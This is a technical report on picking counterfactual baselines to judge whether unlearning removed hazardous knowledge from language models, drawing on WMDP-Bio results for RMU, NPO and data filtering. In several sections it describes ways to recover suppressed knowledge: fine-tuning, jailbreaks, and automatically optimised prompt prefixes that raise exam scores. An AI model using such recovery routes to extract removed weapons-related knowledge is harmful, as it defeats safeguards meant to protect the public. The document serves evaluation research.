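# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when testing whether a dangerous capability is gone

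## What a claim of removal compares

AI developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous capability from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and then test whether the attempt worked. The test compares the treated model with one that lacks the capability. That second model usually doesn't exist, so the evaluator must build it or estimate what it would score. The model or estimated score is called the counterfactual baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make a failed removal look like a success, or a successful one look like a failure.

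*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested Zephyr-7B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download, on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology exam that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. The model answered 64.5% of the questions correctly. The paper then used a method called RSV for unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove knowledge from a model, and the score fell to 27.9%. The model's score on MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, fell only from 60.2% to 56.6%, so the model had not simply stopped working.

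Is the knowledge gone? Every question offers four answers, so blind guessing earns about 25%, and 27.9% is not far off. One way to put a number on the removal is the share of the original advantage that has disappeared:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{tested score}}{\text{original score} - \text{score without the knowledge}}$$

If a model without the knowledge would score 25%, the share removed is 36.6 / 39.5, or 93%. But that 25% is an assumption about guessing, not a score measured on an actual model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model that had never read the relevant biology would still score 35%, because general knowledge is enough to rule out some wrong answers. The share would then be 36.6 / 29.5, or 124%, which is impossible because a treatment can't remove more knowledge than the model had. A more sensible interpretation would be that Zephyr-7B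 now does worse than a model that never learned the biology, probably because the treatment disrupted how it processes biology questions. That disruption could lower the score even if the knowledge were still in the model.

Papers on unlearning differ on what score to aim for. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats a lower WMDP score as a sign of stronger unlearning, while *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) counts a score closer to 25% as better. A model that scores 15% would therefore rank above one that scores 25% by the first standard and below it by the second. Neither standard includes an estimate of what a model without the knowledge would score.

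The score also doesn't show whether the knowledge can return. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish removing information from making it harder to reach. Either could produce a score of 27.9%, and the difference may appear only after further training.

### What there is to remove, and where it sits

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. Zephyr-7B, for example, has about seven billion weights. As the model processes a text, it computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. It then uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are computed anew each time and don't persist.

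A model gets most of its knowledge during pretraining. Developers start from random weights, have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning meant to make the model worse at something.

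To make a model worse at only one thing, a developer needs examples of what it should lose, called the forget set, and examples of what it should keep, called the retain set. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built their biology forget set from research papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They kept the exam questions out of the procedure because they wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it.

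### WMDP-Bio as a proxy

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 having academics and technical consultants write its 3,668 four-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions make up WMDP-Bio.

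A public exam on how to build a weapon would be a hazard. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, is closely related to it, or forms a component of it, and they removed 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Some of the remaining questions look harmless. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one that asks which animal a study used to assess chronic renal insufficiency, with pigs, goats, rats and mice as the options. A reader who had never heard of the study would probably guess rats or mice. A model might also favor those answers, which is one reason a model without the relevant knowledge can score above or below 25%.

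The scoring also matters because the standard method gives the model no way to leave a question blank or say that it does not know. The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the highest as its answer. Ignorance can therefore show up only as wrong letters, which the score does not distinguish from wrong letters with other causes.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score may still be harmless, since it might be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one that someone has just trained to do badly in this subject, because the cause of the low score is then in dispute. *SHRED* (2026) raises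 the problem for the cybersecurity questions, where a larger drop in score can come from real removal of knowledge or from wider damage to the model's competence in the field.

### Ways of taking a capability out

Gradient-based unlearning reverses ordinary training. Where training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set, so that the model becomes bad at predicting such text. Nothing in that procedure protects the rest of the model's knowledge, and a common variant, gradient difference, adds a term for the retain set. In the form that Deeb and Roger use, the developer minimises

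$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where a larger α puts more effort into preserving what should stay.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues published together with the benchmark. It works on the activations at one chosen layer. Let h(t) be the activation of the model in training at token t, h₀(t) the activation of the untouched original, and u a random direction that stays the same throughout. RMU then minimises

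$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \, \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \, \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

The forget term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless value, made large by the constant c, that is hard for later layers to use. The retain term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Only three layers change. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it.

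Ablation disables a component of a network by replacing its activity with a value that does not carry its usual information. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), the components are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many elements, few of which are active at once. Clamping holds the features associated with the unwanted subject at a set value.

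Steering also acts while the model runs, by adding a direction to the activations or removing one. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations away from the representations it targets without changing any weights. This makes it easy to apply, but anyone who has the weights can just as easily run the model without it.

In filtering, the developer removes the relevant documents from the pretraining text and trains the model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, first search every document for terms on a blocklist. In the two-stage version of their filter, a document with two or more such terms goes to a classifier, a small model used to determine whether the content is actually about the unwanted subject.

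### Baselines and the two kinds of error

The original model is the model before any attempt at removal, and the tested model is the result of that attempt. In the Zephyr-7B case, the original scored 64.5% and the tested model 27.9%. With filtering, no earlier version of the model ever had the knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues trained a model of the same design on unfiltered text to serve as the original.

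A baseline is the model or score that stands for "this capability is absent". It might be the 25% score from blind guessing, a better estimate of what an ignorant model would score, or an actual model that never saw the relevant data. Papers also use this word and similar ones for other things. O'Brien and colleagues use "Baseline" for their unfiltered model, which has the knowledge, and Feng and colleagues use "base model" for the model before unlearning. This report calls both original models. Feng and colleagues' closest term for a baseline is "retain model", which developers train from scratch on the retain set alone.

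An evaluator who compares a model's score with a baseline can make two errors. A false absence is concluding that the capability is gone when the model still has it, and a false presence is concluding that the capability is still there when the model lacks it. A baseline set too low makes a false presence more likely, and one set too high makes a false absence more likely. Suppose a model without the knowledge would score 35%, but the evaluator assumes 25%. A model that has lost the knowledge then scores ten points above the baseline, and the evaluator records a false presence. If a model without the knowledge would instead score 25% and the evaluator assumes 35%, a model that scores 33% passes, even though its remaining knowledge raises its score by eight points.

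Errors can also come from sources other than the baseline. If the treatment damages a model's ability to handle an exam's format, the model can fail the exam while keeping the knowledge, so the capability wrongly appears absent whichever baseline is used. A test can also introduce the capability it is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues conclude that current evaluations may overstate or understate the success of unlearning, so an evaluator cannot correct for the problem by adjusting every result in the same direction.

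The two errors harm different people. A false absence is worst for a developer who releases the weights, because nobody can withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* on this point. If the capability turns up a month later, the developer can do little more than publish a correction, and the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access can still withdraw the model or treat it again. Li and colleagues exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from the attacks that RMU has to withstand for a similar reason, because such a company can always apply unlearning immediately before it deploys the model.

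A false presence, where a test wrongly finds that the capability remains, can lead a developer to discard a method that worked. With filtering, this can waste a lot of compute, because each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took a pretraining run of 550 billion tokens. The developer may also respond with more aggressive removal, which takes out legitimate knowledge too. Li and colleagues worry about this especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

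For an open release, wrongly concluding that the capability is gone seems worse than wrongly concluding that it remains. That is a reason to use a strict test, but not one so strict that a model that never had the capability would also fail, because failing would then be no evidence that the capability is there.

### The order of decisions

Before measuring anything, the evaluator has to decide which claim to test, because "the model no longer gives these answers in ordinary use" and "the information is no longer in the weights" need different baselines. The evaluator then needs to know the floor, which is the score that a model without the capability would get on the chosen exam. If the removal or the test involves disabling a component, the evaluator must decide what value to put in its place. If it involves steering, the evaluator needs a control direction to see what any disturbance of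 the same size would have done.

The evaluator then decides whether to train a reference model that never saw the data or use a cheaper substitute, a choice that depends on budget as much as method. It is best to make these choices before running a recovery test, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the tested model to see whether the capability returns, because a capability that returns may have been there all along or may be newly learned. Finally, the evaluator decides how to reach one verdict from several tests that may well disagree.

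## Deciding which kind of absence is claimed

"The capability is gone" can mean at least four things. Zephyr-7B's fall to 27.9% on WMDP-Bio is decent evidence for one of them, that the model won't give out the dangerous biology in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence that a determined attacker couldn't extract the biology or that the weights no longer contain it, and almost no evidence that the model resembles one never trained on the material.

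| Claim | Counterfactual | What would refute it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use: the model does not show the capability when people use it normally | An ignorant model answering the same everyday requests | Everyday prompts that bring the capability out | A company that hosts the model and worries about accidental disclosure |
| Stated effort: nobody can bring the capability out with a given level of access and a given budget | An ignorant model under the same attack | An attack within the budget that gets more from the tested model than from the ignorant one | A company that hosts the model and expects deliberate misuse |
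| No information: the weights hold nothing about it | The weights that would have resulted if the facts had been different | Any way of reading the facts from the weights better than by guessing | A developer who releases the weights |
| Never trained: the model is as it would be without the data | Models trained without the data | A systematic difference from those models | A person who asks a company to delete their data |

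A model can satisfy the ordinary-use claim just by refusing to discuss a subject. Deeb and Roger pair this claim with the simplest test, which is to prompt the model directly and count how often it reveals the information.

The stated-effort claim means little unless it specifies both the attacker's access and the attacker's budget. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish attackers who can only send prompts and read replies from attackers with full access to the model. With enough biology text and computing power, an attacker could train any model in the subject, even one never trained on it before, so the claim has to concern efforts too small to do that.

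### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger give the no-information claim an exact form. Their example is the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, which was 1948. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether it was 1948 or 1949, and call the outcome Y. The training text would give whichever year came up, so the trained weights θ depend on Y. The developer then applies an unlearning procedure U and gets the weights U(θ). The claim is that someone who has these weights and knows exactly how the training and unlearning work, but not how the coin landed, could do no better than chance at guessing the year.

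Mutual information measures how much the weights would help:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the year before studying the weights, which is one bit if a fair coin flip decided the year. H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty left after studying them. Removal is complete when the difference is zero, because studying the weights then does not reduce the uncertainty. If someone could name the right year from the weights nine times out of ten, the weights would still contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it. Weights may differ between training runs for random reasons, such as the order of the documents, as long as the differences are unrelated to the year.

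By this standard, a model that refuses to discuss the WHO fails if the year is still in its weights. A model that always gives the wrong year also fails, because when there are only two possibilities, a reliably wrong answer reveals the right one. Roger makes a similar point in the discussion under the paper's companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. If a developer replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker could notice the pattern and reverse it. On four-option exam questions that nobody could answer better than chance without the relevant knowledge, a score reliably below 25% would show that the model was avoiding the right answers, which requires information about them.

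The definition only fits facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that had never been trained on text about the WHO would still be able to rule out a founding date a million years ago, using a rough knowledge of history. Unlearning could erase that inference only by erasing the general knowledge behind it. If an evaluator applied the zero-information condition to guessable facts, a model with no knowledge of the subject could fail, which would be a false presence.

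Skills such as coding fit even less well, because there is no single answer that could have come out differently while the rest of the training text stayed the same. Testing for them is also a practical problem. Deeb and Roger test for hidden facts by fine-tuning on other facts, which works only if those other facts teach nothing about the hidden ones. Practice at one programming task does help with the next, so they leave coding out, and they dropped the skill-based questions from their version of WMDP. In his post, Roger suggests a partial workaround. Writing Python depends on knowing its syntax, which a developer could try to remove like any other set of facts. But a model that had lost the syntax might still know how to design a program, and a short manual in the prompt could supply the syntax.

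Privacy audits also use mutual information, but with a different Y. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), Y records whether a text belonged to the forget set, and the audit tests whether the activations contain this information. A linear classifier could still identify forget-set texts after all the major unlearning algorithms tested. This suggests that traces remain, though a model might retain a sign that a text belonged to the set without retaining what the text said. If the classifier had failed, that would have proved little, because Deeb and Roger note that such classifiers do badly on RMU models even though jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) can still extract the knowledge.

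### A model that behaves as if it were ignorant

A model can seem to lack a capability in ordinary use and still hold the information behind it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models agreed almost perfectly, so that the bilingual model appeared to its users to have lost its Korean.

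Next they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual one learned much faster. As a control, they had trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The control and the formerly bilingual model had behaved alike before this fine-tuning and differed only in their starting weights, so the head start must have come from something the earlier Korean training left in those weights.

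Korean is a skill, so this result doesn't violate the zero-information condition in its exact form. Deeb and Roger showed a direct violation for facts by recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining that several methods, including RMU, had apparently removed. The Korean experiment is still more troubling for an evaluator, because the comparison used the right baseline, a real model that had never seen the data, and an evaluator who looked only at outputs would still have reported a false absence.

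### Never trained on what?

The never-trained claim sounds clear, but it leaves open exactly what the imaginary model did not see. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used one word for two goals. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure. Untraining undoes the influence of the particular examples in S, so the counterfactual is a model trained on everything else:

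$$A(D \setminus S)$$

Unlearning, in their sense, removes a concept or behaviour of which S is only a sample. Its counterfactual leaves out every example of that concept in the training data, which they call S^full:

$$A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it fails on all circles and all stars.

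For dangerous knowledge, the gap between untraining and unlearning could be large. A model retrained on everything except the PubMed papers in Li and colleagues' forget set would still have been trained on much of the same biology from other sources, and it might score nearly as well as the original. In that case, untraining would have fully succeeded but would be useless as a safety measure. Triantafillou and colleagues accordingly class dangerous knowledge as a problem for unlearning and a person's deletion request as one for untraining. They also warn against checking for dangerous knowledge with membership inference, which is used to infer whether particular texts were in the training data. The check could find no trace of the forget set in a model that could still answer questions about the subject.

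Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Ataee and Triantafillou (Peter Triantafillou, not Eleni, who led the paper on untraining) adopt the distinction and count WMDP as an unlearning benchmark. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose almost the reverse. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data and call what WMDP measures "capability suppression". Until researchers agree, a paper's reference model is a better guide to its claim than the term it uses.

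The choice of reference also determines whether "never trained" is the strongest of the four claims. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a text can still answer questions about it if the same information appears elsewhere in the data. Such a model meets the "never trained" standard even though its weights hold the information. The claim is the strongest only if the counterfactual excludes every source of the capability, and for some capabilities nobody can list them all. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a model could learn from almost anything, and leave such cases out of their definition.

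A claim that a model never learned a capability has to cover pretraining as well. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that unlearning methods could reduce accuracy on the forget set to 0% while the information remained fully restorable. The retrained reference model also showed high accuracy after restoration, because retraining had not removed what it had learned in pretraining.

Even with the right reference, a match is hard to prove. Training involves chance, so retraining yields a slightly different model each time. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning as equality between two distributions, the models that unlearning could produce and the models that retraining could produce. Agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish it. A common relaxation allows a small gap:

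$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta$$

This must hold for every set R of possible models, and also with the two sides swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero recovers exact equality.

Nobody can confirm that a model was trained without particular data by inspecting the finished model alone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights, so the weights don't reveal which data produced them. The paper concludes that the model's owner must offer auditable evidence of the procedure. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) develops one form of this evidence, a cryptographic proof that the owner carried out the deletion correctly.

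### When the data had made the model worse

When the data to be removed is false, the never-trained counterfactual can get more facts right than the original model. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) call the goal in such cases restorative unlearning, meaning that the model should lose the falsehoods and regain the knowledge they displaced. Starting with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, they further trained Llama-3 8B on passages containing false versions, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Their counterfactual was the model before this extra training.

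In one version of the experiment, the false passages lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 45.7%. Gradient ascent on those passages lowered it further, to 35.3%, while negative preference optimization, which treats each passage as an example of what not to write, brought it back to 63.4%. After gradient ascent, the model repeated its earlier wrong answer on only 12% of the questions that the false passages had spoiled, but it gave a new wrong answer on 66% of them. Gradient ascent would therefore have passed a test that checked only for the planted falsehoods.

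Recovery has limits too. When Rezaei and colleagues instead inserted five of the people's names into unrelated passages, accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the three algorithms they tried raised it above 33%. Recovery matters more for poisoned training data than for hazardous knowledge, which seldom displaces anything worth recovering.

### Does safety need this much?

One objection is that if nobody can extract the information, it hardly matters whether the weights still contain it. Deeb and Roger accept in principle that safety may only require the information to be hard enough to reach. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) go further in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and suggest that suppressing outputs is often the interested parties' actual goal.

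It is difficult to tell when information is hard enough to reach, because an evaluator can't try every jailbreak. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU withstood many automated attacks but failed against handwritten ones. A stated-effort claim therefore rests on a sample of attacks, and someone may later find a better one. The stronger claim is that the weights hold no information about a fact, in which case no prompt can extract it. For unguessable facts, this claim is in one respect easier to test, because the evaluator can fine-tune the model directly and need not anticipate every prompt.

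That reply seems right, but it doesn't apply to the never-trained claim. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested a retrained model against the paper's own fixed criteria for successful unlearning. The model passed in only 1 of 45 settings, so those criteria would mostly produce false presences. A fine-tuning test also can't prove that information is absent, since a better method might recover it.

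A commenter on Roger's post wondered whether testing by fine-tuning is too strict, since even perfect removal of everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole of exactly that shape, which a little fine-tuning would fill. Roger answered that if the hole were that easy to fill, an attacker might be able to fill it too. That is a good answer for a released model, whether or not the hole counts as removal.

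Some dangers also remain after any kind of removal. A user can paste the missing material into the prompt, a capable model may rediscover it, and someone can misuse knowledge that the developer meant to keep.

### Matching the claim to the threat

The ordinary-use and stated-effort claims are often enough for a company that hosts its model, because it can still respond when someone finds a new attack. For an open release, the no-information claim is the natural one, at least for facts. As Bogen and colleagues note, downloadable weights cannot carry system-level filters, so anyone building on the model has to add their own, which an attacker won't do.

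Deletion requests concern how a company used someone's data, which suppressing outputs does not address. Machine learning researchers usually read the European Union's "right to be forgotten" as covering trained models, which leads to the untraining form of the never-trained claim. Bogen and colleagues stress that the legal question is still open. They also warn that the person making the request may not get what they expect, because a model retrained without their phone number could still produce it by generalising from other numbers.

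Shankar and colleagues rank the needs differently. For hazardous knowledge, they ask for "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They ask for something weaker for memorised personal data. They rank by the strength of the likely attacker, so it makes sense to demand more for hazardous knowledge. But equivalence to retraining is the wrong standard if the forget set is only a sample of the dangerous material, because the retrained model could have learned the rest.

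## Finding the score of a model that lacks the capability

For a four-option exam, evaluators usually put the floor at the 25% that blind guessing earns. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds that number into its metric by rescaling an accuracy R so that 25% counts as zero:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{R - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

But WMDP-Bio is easier to guess than that. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, which can be done without knowing any biology or even reading the questions.

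### Answering without the question

O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models only the four options for each question, without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorised answers probably don't explain these scores, at least for Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. The technique comes from *Artifacts or Abduction*, in which Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried it with four models on three other exams. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a majority baseline, by up to 33 points.

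All three of O'Brien and colleagues' guessers got the same 405 questions right. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared about 180, so they were probably picking up the same cues. One of the 405 asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate, and the right option is both the longest and the most technical. O'Brien and colleagues removed all 405 and called the other 868 questions the robust subset.

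The table compares the unfiltered model with two models trained on text without the flagged biology documents. The last column shows results on a fill-in version of the exam, explained below.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable | 868 robust | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |

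(The strong-filter scores on the guessable and robust questions average to 39.3%, so the printed 39.91% may be a slip.)

The filtered models do much better on the guessable questions than on the rest, as one would expect from models that guess. They still score below 46%, so they evidently don't use answer length as well as they could. That score shows how much answer length gives away on the exam, but it is too high to be the floor for these models.

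### A good guesser that looks knowledgeable

Suppose an evaluator has only the strong-filter model's score of about 40% and assumes a floor of 25%. By the share-removed formula from the start of this report, the filter removed 46% of the original model's advantage, so more than half of the hazardous knowledge seems to remain. If the model actually lacks that knowledge and is guessing well, this conclusion is a false presence.

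Dropping the guessable questions doesn't fix the problem. On the robust subset, the same calculation gives 47%, because both models' scores fall while the assumed floor stays at 25%. That floor may still be too low for the remaining questions. Llama 3.3's score when shown only the answer options corresponds to 696 right answers. Subtracting the 405 that all three guessers got right leaves 291, or 33.5% of the robust subset. The other two guessers' figures are 28.7% and 26.8%. If the floor were 33.5%, the filter would have removed 88% of the advantage.

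That floor could be too high, though, because Llama 3.3 is ten times the size of the filtered models and knows a lot of biology. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchMarker* how such knowledge can help even when the question is missing. In their example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the odd one out, which is a shortcut. It might also work out that the question is probably about recycling, in which case it has more or less answered the original question. To tell these cases apart, they ask models to guess the missing question as well as the answer, and they count a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong.

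The table suggests that something similar happens on WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model beats the strong-filter model by 24 points on the guessable questions and by less than 9 on the robust ones. If the 405 guessable questions tested only skill at guessing, the gap on them should be small, since the two models have the same design and the same amount of training. An evaluator who discards them loses the questions on which biology knowledge made the most difference.

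A model that can guess from the options may not do so when it can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose reliance on the options, and found no sign of it when the models also saw the question. So an options-only score isn't necessarily a floor. An options-only score from a stronger model can even exceed the full-exam score of a model that has the knowledge. The unfiltered model, which has the knowledge, scores 52.79% on the full exam, while Llama 3.3 scores 54.67% without the questions. An evaluator who used Llama's score as the floor would wrongly report that the knowledge was absent from an untreated model.

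The estimated score could also be too low, because simply prompting a model with the options can understate how much they reveal about the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tunes models on the options alone. One of them, Qwen3-4B, scored 23% on the exam MMLU-Pro when prompted without this training, and higher after it. The paper also reports a score of 51% on MMMU-Pro, an exam about images with ten options per question, with neither the image nor the question provided. Letting a model reason before it answers seems to matter less, since *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that it produced only small gains in options-only tests.

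The floor also depends on which material the imagined model never saw. *SHRED* questions whether a model trained without WMDP's forget set would fall to 25%. A keyword from the right answer appears in the forget set for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of those matches are accidental. The paper examines five cybersecurity matches by hand and counts one as real, though five is far too few to estimate a rate. One of the accidental matches is for a question about the output of a short C program. A model has to work out that answer rather than recall it from a document, so a model that had never seen the forget set might well get it right.

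### Hiding the options

The fill-in version, known as a cloze test, removes the options from the prompt. The evaluator runs the model four times, once with each candidate answer after the question, and selects the answer a with the highest average log-probability:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{|a|} \log P(a \mid \text{question})$$

Dividing by the length |a| keeps long answers from scoring lower than short ones just because they have more words to predict. The model can't compare the options, so it can't look for the odd one out. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, leaving 1,076. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses the same test to measure forgetting.

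The strong-filter model scores 24.44% on the cloze test, about what blind guessing would give. This is the best evidence in the table that the model's 40% on the full exam came largely from seeing the answer options.

But the cloze test is hard even for models that have the knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.43% on the full exam but only 46.28% on the cloze test. The unfiltered model scores only 11 points above the 25% expected by chance, which leaves little room to detect partial knowledge. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust multiple-choice questions, but they score about the same on the cloze test (36.15% and 36.34%). So a model could keep some useful knowledge and still score close to chance.

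### A broken model that looks ignorant

A model can also score 25% because it can no longer answer anything. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowered the WMDP score to 28% and RMU lowered it to 27%, so by the usual test the two did about equally well. On one question about RNA viruses, both treated models switched from the right answer, B, to D. When asked to answer in words, the NPO model repeated "@nate", and the RMU model wrote a fragment unrelated to the question.

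Fan and colleagues then looked at the scores each model gave the answer letters. NPO had pushed A, B, C and D down to similarly low values, so its answer was close to a random pick among four letters it was very unlikely to output. RMU had left the overall pattern of scores closer to the original and mainly changed how the options ranked. NPO also damaged other abilities. The NPO model got 46% on MMLU, against 60% for the RMU model, and did much worse at following instructions and solving maths problems in free text.

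Neither unlearned model's WMDP score shows whether its biology knowledge is gone. Fan and colleagues also had a second model check whether each free-form answer implied the correct one. 70% of the original model's answers did, compared with 16% of the RMU model's and 2% of the NPO model's. The 16% suggests that some of the knowledge survived RMU. The 2% is weak evidence that NPO removed it, because a model that writes gibberish would score about zero even if it retained the knowledge.

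Adding an "I don't know" option lets a model decline to answer instead of guessing. In *Leak@k* (2025), the original model chose that option on 12.4% of WMDP-Bio questions, the RMU model on 62.5% and the NPO model on 94.2%. The paper interprets the NPO result as effective removal, although it also reports frequent gibberish. A model that had only learned to give all biology text a low probability would also choose "I don't know", so the result is consistent with ignorance but doesn't establish it.

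Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured the floor directly by using invented facts. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people, drawn from twelve possible cities, and then made the models unlearn some of the people. The floor was the score of copies that had never learned about those people. In some of the unlearned models, Kaleem had frozen the lower layers, so the facts were certainly still there. Accuracy barely distinguished these models from the never-taught ones.

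The probability of the right city did distinguish the never-taught model from the unlearned ones. On GPT-2 Small, the never-taught model gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0, or roughly one chance in 8,000. The unlearned models averaged between −28 and −46, or less than one chance in a trillion. Some of this difference was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of the right city for people no model had learned about. But the drop was larger for the people targeted for unlearning, which suggests suppression, just as an exam score reliably below chance would. These were small models giving one-word answers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to WMDP-Bio.

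A model can also score low because it isn't used to multiple-choice exams. Filtering might have removed biology exams from the training text along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after applying their blocklist to keep out hazardous biology. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%, about two points each. If unfamiliarity had been lowering the weak-filter model's score, that model should have gained more than the unfiltered one, but the gap stayed just under ten points. This check would be harder to interpret with an unlearned model, since even harmless fine-tuning can bring suppressed knowledge back.

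### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Feng and colleagues compare three ways of reading an answer from the same model. The standard method takes the most probable of the four letters, and the cloze test takes the most probable answer text. In the third, the model writes freely and the evaluator checks what it wrote.

Feng and colleagues applied an attack that automatically searches for a string of text to put before every question. With one such string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when graded on the letter it chose, but only 26.3% when graded on the answer it generated. Unlearning therefore seems to have failed by the first measure and worked by the second. They conclude that the attack may be raising multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the information is in the model. In a separate experiment, they optimised a string on a copy of a small model that had memorised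 the exam. That string raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so the prompt itself can apparently supply some of the answers.

The 26.3% also has to be compared with what guessing would earn. If the model can see the four options while it writes, 26.3% looks like chance. If it has to produce the answer without seeing them, guessing would earn close to zero, and 26.3% would be substantial evidence of knowledge.

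The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking of methods. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to the prompt that would make Zephyr-7B give the right answer, before and after unlearning. When the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, RMU and NPO reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to be the most probable of all next tokens, both methods reduced the success rate a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate on the biology questions, while NPO raised it above the original model's.

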